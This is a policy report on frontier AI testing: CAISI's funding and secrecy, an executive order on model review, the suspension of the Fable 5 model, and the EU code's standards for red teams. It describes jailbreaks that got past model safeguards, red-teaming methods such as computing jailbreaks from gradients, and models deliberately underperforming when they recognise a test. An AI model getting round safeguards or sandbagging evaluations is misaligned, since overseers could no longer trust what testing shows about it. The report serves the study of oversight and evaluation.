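CAISI focuses on abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking and help with weapons. One of its newer tools is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale AI developed it with CAISI and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best models answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

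Experts from other agencies can join an evaluation, and many give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This is an advantage over most private red teams, because a nuclear weapons specialist may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer would work.

CAISI shares its findings with the developer, which decides how to respond. NIST describes the result as "voluntary product improvements". If CAISI found that a model gave expert help with nerve agents, it could warn the company and other parts of government, but it would have no power of its own to delay the launch.

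By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The agreements also cover assessments after release, so the total is not a count of pre-release tests alone. It also does not show how long each evaluation took or whether a developer changed anything as a result.

UK AISI, the British counterpart, also depends on developers for access. It helped test Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's launch on 9 June 2026, and its red team lead, Xander Davies, posted some of the findings on X that day. His colleagues had developed a jailbreak within a few hours that obtained harmful answers to single questions about hacking. After two more days, it sometimes worked on tasks that took several steps. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the institute described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide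 range of dangerous help.

Anthropic released the model anyway, as it was entitled to. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which was consistent with Davies's post but more reassuring. Because he posted on launch day, outsiders could compare the two accounts, but it was too late to argue for a delay.

### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, puts the figure at $15 million. Either sum is small for an office that has to keep up with at least five of the world's richest AI developers.

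The office has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was acting director. By then the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI used to publish some of its findings. In June 2026 Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put a new executive order into effect. In August members of Congress began asking about the lack of reports, and CAISI had still not resumed publishing them when the Associated Press reported on the office in November.

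Two former officials also told the news agency that the administration had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could be right, and without published reports, outsiders would struggle to detect any interference.

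### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mostly with defending computer networks, but Section 3 concerns the release of frontier models. That section gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a benchmark and a voluntary framework. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, has only a consulting role.

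The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The departments must also set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, consults other officials and then decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

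A developer can work out for itself whether a model has passed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, like the one in President Biden's revoked order, but it has to ask the government whether the model has passed a threshold set by a secret benchmark. The government will share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under the voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early. The order's aim is for these partners to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Its section on cyber defence gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of the operators it is meant to help.

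The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The clause does not mention public release, although news reports often shorten it to 30 days before release. If a company planned to give the model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access would start no earlier than 30 January. The order does not specify whether officials could keep testing in March. Thirty days is a maximum, so handing over the model three days before the partners got it would still fit the wording.

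The order sets no consequence for a bad result. Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. This clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3. The order separately preserves the powers that other laws give to federal departments, including export control, which the government used against Anthropic ten days later.

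The NSA's role has also drawn criticism from the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which objects that the agency's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on AI developers for money, assess models against the standard, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. It concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources, but argues that this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

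This would make errors less likely, though developers still wouldn't know in advance what score would make a model "covered". The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. That would be easier to justify than publishing the benchmark, since the criteria for giving a bank early access need not reveal methods of attack.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. The White House kept all of it private, although the benchmarks and thresholds are classified and the framework itself is not, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

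Most of what outsiders know comes from people whom officials briefed at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of that date cites unnamed sources who gave these details:

- The framework covers closed models, whose developers do not let others download them, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.
- It leaves out open models, and nothing in it restricts them once they are public.
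- During the 30-day review, only some employees can use the model, which has to be in a high-security environment with detailed logs of access.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

These details may be inexact. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that officials did not let people at the meeting photograph or scan the document, so companies have been relying largely on memory. The reported definition also differs from the order, which contains no exclusion for open models and uses the NSA's cyber benchmark as the test.

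Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. That makes the findings less likely to be out of date at launch. But if testers find a serious flaw in the third week of a 30-day review, the developer has about a week to fix it and have the model red-teamed again. Testing both an early version and the final one would help with both problems, but it would take more staff than CAISI has.

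The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model because its developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, while a company can still add a filter to a closed model or switch it off. One explanation for the exclusion is that a voluntary American scheme has little influence over developers in China, which produces several of the most advanced open models. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those developers. That doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out open models from American companies, which could also volunteer.

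Little more has come out since. In late August the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September Axios reported that industry sources still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review a model or exactly which models were covered. The final copy shown to companies had no process for reporting incidents to the public. But in October NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, including notifying the government (ExecutiveGov, *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*).

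Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four federal bodies on 1 September for information about the framework, its legal basis and the companies involved. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) sets out the request. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but around the end of October the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

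Keeping a hacking benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train on published questions and attackers could learn what the government fears most. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on who reviews a model or how the government protects a company's secrets. Smaller developers also have a practical objection to the secrecy, and Nolan (2026) reports critics' warnings that a private rulebook may give some companies a head start. A company that knows the rules can plan its launch around a review, while Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says companies outside the process are left guessing. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

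### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

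According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. SiliconANGLE had at first connected the government's action with UK AISI's jailbreak. Sexton adds that the report reached administration officials who had not been involved in the earlier evaluations.

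On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the American use of export controls on frontier models.

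The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company obeyed but objected that the jailbreak was narrow. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the administration did not publish a technical case against it.

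Over the next two weeks Anthropic worked with the government on a fix. It trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

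The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* links the decision to the added safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was vaguer, writing in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" and ensure "alignment across the US Government". Fortune (2026) also reported that he explained the decision in terms of alignment with American interests.

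"Approve" is an odd word in a system without preclearance, since Fable 5 had not needed the government's approval to launch. In practice, though, it needed approval to return. The administration never stated what standard the model had to meet. If the safeguards had to be impossible to get round, probably no current model would pass, but if a jailbreak only had to give hackers nothing new, Fable 5 may already have passed on 12 June. Anthropic had let the government test the model before release, but that did not prevent a recall three days later.

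Officials may still have been right to act quickly. They had a report from a major technology company about a model with exceptional hacking ability, and waiting for a full evaluation could have been dangerous if the problem had been as serious as the report made it sound. But an emergency power can come with a published standard, a deadline for giving reasons and a quick test by the government's own experts. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law.

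The company has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A shared scale would give officials and companies specific criteria to debate, but the government would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model from users.

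### Proposals for mandatory review

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Under both texts, the government would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to check developers' safety claims and procedures. Sexton compares them with the compulsory review he wants, which a model would have to pass before release.

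Sexton is arguing for a stricter law, and the table follows his account of the two texts.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | If the tester runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, not the verifiers | No required judgment before release, so apparently no delay |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | No required judgment before release, so apparently no delay |
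| Third Way memo | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | The reviewing body, under powers from Congress | No rule |

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The 72 hours would start when the verifier determined that there was a danger, so the deadline would not limit how long testing could take. Sexton describes nothing in the bill that would make a developer delay a launch until the verifier finished. His main criticism is that neither text requires anyone to decide, before a model's public release, whether to block it.

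His own proposal would require that decision and forbid the release of a model that failed. Among other things, he says a law should cover every developer of frontier models, require testing to continue after release, and give early access to people who defend critical infrastructure. He says decisions to block a model should be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, but he doesn't explain what should happen if the reviewer reaches no decision.

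The whole system could depend on how that gap is filled. If a model could go on sale whenever the reviewer missed a deadline, a developer could supply it late and answer questions slowly until time ran out. But an understaffed office could block a model for months without finding anything wrong if release had to wait for the review to finish. A workable rule might start the review period only when the testers have all the access they need, and allow one short extension, with reasons given in writing. After that, the reviewer would have to identify a specific danger or let the release go ahead.

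Congress may return to the subject soon. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress, has promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. She did so after a government watchdog published a critical report on chatbots in November 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*.

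### Delay, capacity and political misuse

Developers release frontier models every few months, but a government review can take years. Sexton acknowledges this, citing the Food and Drug Administration, which in June 2026 approved a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years. A review that slow would probably be obsolete by the time it finished, because the developer would already be working on a later model. It would also delay useful models, including those that help defenders find software flaws.

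Sexton would reduce the delay by reviewing a model throughout its development, which should leave less to do at the end. Trusted defenders could also start using the model before the public does. The present system can also cause long interruptions, as when export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and Anthropic's customers had no warning and no date for its return. A developer could plan around a fixed 30-day review much more easily.

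The more serious difficulty is capacity. CAISI could not examine every frontier model thoroughly on $10 million or $15 million a year, and a law requiring it to would produce either queues or superficial tests. Sexton wants Congress to give it at least $100 million, a figure that the America First Policy Institute and the original Great American AI Act draft also proposed. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the office's funding.

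Money would not solve all of these problems, because testers still lack a standard method for judging how safely AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, behave in the real world. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that a tester who checked only whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake it had made along the way. Checking every step takes much more work. Private verifiers would add staff, but developers would pay them, as they will pay the auditors in Illinois. The verifiers would also find it harder than a government agency to get classified information.

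Government testing may still be necessary even if companies hire their own evaluators. The companies that signed the 2026 Accord, for example, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But companies can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. A government tester with statutory powers would be harder to dismiss, and could compare competing companies' models using information the companies wouldn't share with each other.

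The strongest objection is that an administration could use its power over releases to punish companies it dislikes or favour those it likes. Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down before the Fable 5 directive. Sexton asks whether officials would have issued a similar order over a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers about as capable as Fable 5. He does not show that the directive was retaliation, but nobody can rule that out from the public record, because the government did not publish a standard for judging whether it treated the two companies alike.

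He replies that the government already has an effective veto, so a statute requiring published evidence and equal treatment would restrain it. This argument is partly persuasive, and licensed verifiers might also make the test results more independent of the White House. However, the FRONTIER Act would give the power to suspend a model to the Commerce Secretary, a political appointee who also has authority over export controls.

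A new review law would not automatically remove the government's existing power to restrict models through export controls. A model could pass a mandatory review and days later lose its foreign users to an export directive. To prevent that, Congress would have to limit the use of export controls against models that had passed, for instance by requiring new evidence of danger, a written explanation and a prompt retest. Sexton's memo does not propose such a limit, so developers could face two vetoes under his law, the review and the export directive.

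## What makes a red team serious

Several of the laws, codes and commitments described so far set conditions for testers, though none defines a "serious" red team. The most detailed conditions are in Appendix 3 of the EU's voluntary code of practice, where Samwald and colleagues set out how a company should evaluate a model before putting it on the market. The appendix covers all model evaluations, including red teaming, and deals with the testers' expertise, independence, access to the model, time and resources, as well as with elicitation.

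It also requires every evaluation to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, and external validity if the result holds in the outside world. It is reproducible if someone else can repeat it and get the same result. Red teaming can have high external validity because the testers behave like real attackers. Reproducibility is harder to achieve, since two experts who improvise their attacks are unlikely to have the same conversation with a model. Testers can partly solve this by keeping every prompt and answer, so that others can replay the attacks that worked.

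Recent guidance from other official bodies focuses on tests that are easier to standardise. CAISI's draft AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on the draft until the end of March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, published a best-practice document that leaves out "red-team testing", tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. In August, NIST (2026) sought comments on another draft, AI 200-2, from people who conduct evaluations and people who use the reports, such as procurement specialists. The European appendix addresses who should attack a model, for how long and with what access. Guidance on benchmarks cannot settle these questions, because a benchmark has no attacker.

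The fullest public comparison of what companies do comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its November 2025 edition compared eight companies. A later edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026, so it predates Anthropic's release of Fable 5. Both editions rely mainly on system cards and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so they are a good guide to what companies report about their testing but a weaker guide to how well the testers worked.

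### Expertise

Under Appendix 3, an evaluation team must "combine technical expertise with relevant domain knowledge" of the risk. The appendix gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
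- three years' work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

This is more specific than the White House commitments, which refer to "independent experts". A team needs both kinds of knowledge because getting an answer out of a model and judging the answer are different skills. An engineer may not know whether a laboratory procedure would work, and a biologist may give up when the model first refuses.

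Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 show what specialists can add. Nine experts in biology and two in chemistry attacked the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the system card, they found it strong at bringing together published research but overconfident about whether steps in a synthesis would work. It also needed "significant guidance" in the catastrophic scenarios. A tester without their training could easily have overestimated the danger from the same confident answers. With a more capable model, such a tester could miss the danger.

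A team can meet the code's examples and still lack the knowledge that matters. A company might test its model for help with biological weapons by hiring a computational biologist with a PhD and a machine-learning engineer with five years' experience, neither of whom has ever grown a virus. They can check the model's written instructions against the literature, but they may not recognise that a casual remark about why a culture keeps dying is what a novice would need. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related problem, that text-based tests are poor at capturing tacit laboratory knowledge, the practical skill that people rarely write down.

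The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to address that problem by co-funding and coordinating an uplift study of novices in a physical laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran the study with models including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Few companies could repeat such a study for every release, so most red teams will still depend on experts' judgment. The best experts have done the difficult step themselves. The code leaves room for them because its qualifications are only "indicative". A self-taught hacker with a long record of breaking into systems could qualify. The AI Office could also object to a team that has strong credentials but the wrong experience.

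### Independence

A company that follows the code must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. Staff who built a model may share the assumptions that led to its flaws, and they work for people who want to release it. Outsiders are less likely to have either problem, although much depends on their contract.

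One of the code's two exceptions lets a company do without outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. To claim this, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and must know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.

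The reference model can be one that was on the market before the code was published in July 2025, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore avoid outside testing by comparing a new model with an old one that no outsider had tested. The exception should rarely help with a new flagship model, because companies usually release those to outscore earlier ones.

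The other exception applies if the company searches early for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the company then allowed 20 business days for testing, it would have to open the call at least eight weeks before launch, so a search begun three weeks before launch would be hard to describe as early. A company that finds nobody must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

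Evaluators are scarce. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, did not evaluate GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that METR had limited capacity and gave priority to a longer collaboration with OpenAI.

The code's first draft would have had companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and The Decoder quotes it as naming the AI Office as one possible tester. The final appendix does not give the AI Office that role. Some industry bodies still objected to the third draft's external risk assessments as "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

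The table shows what companies reported about outside testing. A "helpful-only" version of a model has no filters and has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

| Developer and model, 2026 | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Same figure in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Pre-release version with its full written reasoning | Not stated | Not stated |
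| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Filters off | 2 to 3 weeks | 3 to 5 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research and Irregular | Helpful-only | Not stated | No outside testing mentioned |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Seven organisations, including CAISI and UK AISI | Helpful-only | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | More than 5 weeks |
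| Z.ai (Zhipu), GLM-5 | None commissioned | None | None | Not stated |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral | No public mention | Not stated | Not stated | No mention; Mistral not covered |

Meta made the clearest advance. It mentioned no outside testers for Llama 4, but mentioned eight organisations for Muse Spark. Google DeepMind began naming its testers, but its longest test became shorter. Z.ai reported in 2025 that a Chinese government academy had evaluated its model for general safety. In 2026 it said it had not commissioned independent organisations to test for dangerous abilities. Both statements may be accurate, since a general safety test need not cover dangerous abilities.

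#### Who pays

OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors and gives them free use of its models for the tests. Some assessors decline the money, and OpenAI says no payment depends on the result. It described only CAISI, UK AISI and METR as having no financial ties to it and no material commercial dependence on it. Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio appear only on its list of organisations with no governance ties. Google DeepMind also pays its testers and checks their independence beforehand.

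A paid test can still be useful, and a rule against paying testers would leave the work to governments and a few charities. The larger danger is that a tester will soften a report in the hope of another contract. The same specialists now work for several developers. Apollo Research, for instance, tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Having several clients makes a firm less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives the firm a reason to avoid a reputation for causing trouble.

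Appendix 3 does little about this. Its qualifications for outside evaluators cover expertise, information security and confidentiality, so only the word "independent" addresses financial ties. Stricter rules on those ties apply to auditors in Illinois and to experts the European Commission itself appoints. A company could apply both sets of rules to its red teamers without waiting for a law to require it.

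#### Who chooses the questions

An outside tester who runs the developer's questions and applies the developer's scoring is closer to a contractor than an adversary. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that outside testers chose their own methods for testing Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company's own experts then rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports.

Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design helped Meta with its work on biological risk for Muse Spark, including threat modelling, experimental design and the interpretation of results. This probably improved Meta's tests, but a consultant who helped design an evaluation is badly placed to notice what the design missed.

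Outsiders could provide a stronger check by reviewing the company's own evaluations, including whether it asked the right questions and drew reasonable conclusions. The Future of Life Institute looked for such reviews and found none mentioned for any of the nine companies' models.

#### Who may publish

OpenAI's outside assessors can publish freely about a model after its release if they base their work on the released version. They need OpenAI's approval to publish findings from before release, because a confidentiality agreement covers that period. OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards contain, although it lets assessors check its summaries for accuracy. Anthropic reported that evaluators may publish after the company reviews, and possibly redacts, their work. Google DeepMind reported only that it publishes its own summaries. None of the three companies chose the questionnaire's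 option of promising in advance to reproduce an independent report without redactions.

A company can review a tester's report without distorting it. METR published its findings on an earlier OpenAI model and stated that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. Readers could trust that report more because METR had disclosed the review. When a company publishes only its own summary, readers can't tell whether the tester would have described the result the same way.

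Under these arrangements, a developer could satisfy much of the wording on outside testing with very little independence. It could hire a qualified firm, give it 200 prompts and a scoring guide, and forbid it to publish. The system card could then truthfully report that external experts had tested the model and found no serious risk. The code provides one remedy by requiring a company to give the AI Office any available reports by these evaluators and to say whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. Officials could notice from this that the firm had never chosen a question of its own, but the public probably could not.

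### Access

A model that refuses a request reveals little about what it could have answered. Appendix 3 therefore requires "adequate access", which includes, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. It gives a helpful-only version as an example, if the company has one. Testers may also need the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and data from inside the model:

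- activations, the numbers that pass through the model as it processes a prompt;
- gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output;
- logits, the raw scores from which it chooses its next word.

An attacker who can download a model can see all of this, and can use gradients to compute a jailbreak instead of guessing one. If the model stays on the company's servers, such access lets testers find weaknesses faster than an outside attacker could. The code also entitles testers to information such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and earlier test results. Testers who know which attacks succeeded last time don't have to spend time finding them again.

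UK AISI has had some of the deepest access that companies have reported. It could examine a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.7 with and without reasoning, and read the full chain of thought. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards and confidential information about how they worked, including the design of a monitoring system, the policy on biological content and the monitoring models' reasoning. OpenAI says this helped the institute find weaknesses more easily.

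Google DeepMind's outside testers had a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro with filters switched off. That is less than helpful-only access, because the model can still refuse because of its training. If testers score refusals as failures to do the task, their report will understate the model's capabilities. The code requires engineering support so that testers can identify refusals and software bugs that might "lead to artificially lowered capability estimates".

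Testers also need access to the model with its safeguards on. Under Appendix 3, the more a company relies on a safeguard to call a risk acceptable, the broader and deeper the tests of that safeguard should be. If a filter is all that prevents a model from explaining how to make a nerve agent, a quick check that it blocks obvious requests would not be enough.

A test can also fail because the testers had the wrong version. An outside team might get full, helpful-only access to a model in January, and the company might then train it for two more months before releasing it in April. The team's report would accurately describe a version that was never released. Changes after testing can be smaller. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final evaluations, but the summary model card did not mention them. OpenAI gave assessors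 both early versions of GPT-5.5 and the final launch candidates, which lets them start early and then check whether their findings still hold.

### Time and resources

The code requires that testers have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Unusually, it also gives a number, "at least 20 business days", as appropriate for most risks and methods. Four working weeks is modest for this work, because new attacks often build on what testers learned from failed ones, and an expert who finds a worrying answer may need several days to check whether it would work.

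The longest continuous access that OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving any outside evaluator was two to three weeks, or at most 15 business days. Both companies have signed the code, but these figures do not prove that either fell short of it. The code's 20 days are an example, and they include design and analysis, which testers can partly do without the model. It is also not always clear which model an answer describes, because the questionnaire's introduction still listed the companies' 2025 models. Even so, the figures suggest that outside testers of leading models have had close to the minimum time, or less.

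The timing of tests matters as well as their length. OpenAI reported that outside tests finished only after many of its own teams had begun using the model, while Meta reported finishing them before its model was in such use. Tests on OpenAI's schedule could still protect the public from misuse, but they would finish too late to catch the dangers of internal use.

Testers need enough computing power to make use of their time. The code requires a computing budget that allows long, simultaneous and repeated runs, along with adequate staff and engineering help, but it gives no figures. As an indication of scale, UK AISI allowed GPT-5.5 up to 50 million or 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in simulated attacks on computer networks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all capped outside testers' use, though at higher limits than for ordinary customers.

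A cap on prompts can mean that little testing happens over a long period. If a company gives testers 20 business days but only 100 prompts a day, they can make 2,000 attempts in total. A program that generates attacks could use that many in an afternoon. The company could accurately report four weeks of external red teaming without revealing that the testers had spent most of that time waiting. Stating the number of attempts and the computing budget beside the dates would prevent this.

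### Elicitation

A model's performance depends heavily on how people use it. The same model may fail at a hacking task in a chat window and succeed when it can run commands, read error messages and try again. Appendix 3 requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", so that testers don't underestimate the model and it can't deceive them by deliberately performing badly. This deception is harder to prevent when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

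The appendix sets two minimum standards for testers. They must match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the risk scenario, and they must test the model as customers are likely to use it, including with the tools it will have. The company must consider any product it plans to build with the model. It must also consider known products built on similar models, unless it can rule out that its own model will be used the same way.

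The skill and resources a red team needs depend on the attackers it represents. A tester might need only ordinary prompts and public software to represent a lone amateur, but a team representing a well-funded criminal group would need custom tools, many attempts and perhaps further training of the model. If anyone can download the model, testers should assume that attackers will try to remove its refusals through further training.

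In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that three of eight companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) had described their elicitation methods. By June 2026, Meta and xAI had done so too, bringing the total to five of nine, though xAI's description covered only testing versions without safeguards. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had published nothing on the subject. This is particularly concerning in the case of DeepSeek and Z.ai, because they release models that anyone can download and modify.

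Repeated attempts matter when testing abilities as well as safeguards. If a model solves a hacking challenge on 5% of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is about 46% in 12 independent attempts and about 79% in 30. OpenAI ran each of its hacking challenges 16 times on GPT-5.5 and used the results to estimate the model's chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. Meta reported results for between one and 30 attempts on a similar set of challenges.

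A test could meet every other condition and still mislead. For example, qualified outsiders might spend four weeks with a helpful-only model, but use it only through a plain chat window and give it one attempt at each task. They report that it can't break into a company network. Three months later, customers are using the model in a coding product where it runs commands and works for hours without help, and in that product it can break into a company network. Under the code's standard on expected use, this gap would count against the test if the company had planned such a product or knew that similar models already worked that way.

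Companies sometimes acknowledge such limits. Meta ran some of its sensitive evaluations without external tools and described the results as a lower-bound estimate of the model's ability. Readers can then allow for the model doing better with tools. The estimate would be misleading only if Meta treated it as the most the model could do.

### Developers' reasons for limiting outsiders

Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. A helpful-only model would be valuable to criminals, and each outsider with access adds an account that a thief could take over. The code therefore requires security measures when testers get deeper access. Companies also want to keep unreleased products secret from competitors. Some findings are themselves dangerous, since a full report on a successful biological test might contain the instructions the safeguards are meant to withhold.

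These reasons justify vetting testers, making them work on secure premises and removing dangerous details from public reports, but not giving a vetted team three days instead of four weeks or keeping the length of the test secret. A company can publish who tested a model, which version they tested, how long they had and what they concluded without revealing any harmful answers. It can give the dangerous details to a government body that can handle them.

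Confidentiality can also protect the testers' work from the developer. If a company records every attack, it can train the model to resist those particular prompts, and the next test's results will look better than they should. Appendix 3 forbids companies from storing or analysing outside evaluators' inputs and outputs without express permission. Google DeepMind reported that it does not log them, though testers share some examples by agreement so that the company can fix problems. OpenAI offered not to retain the data if evaluators asked and it was technically possible. Unless evaluators have already given permission, they should not have to ask, because the code requires the company to ask them.

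#### Protection from legal action

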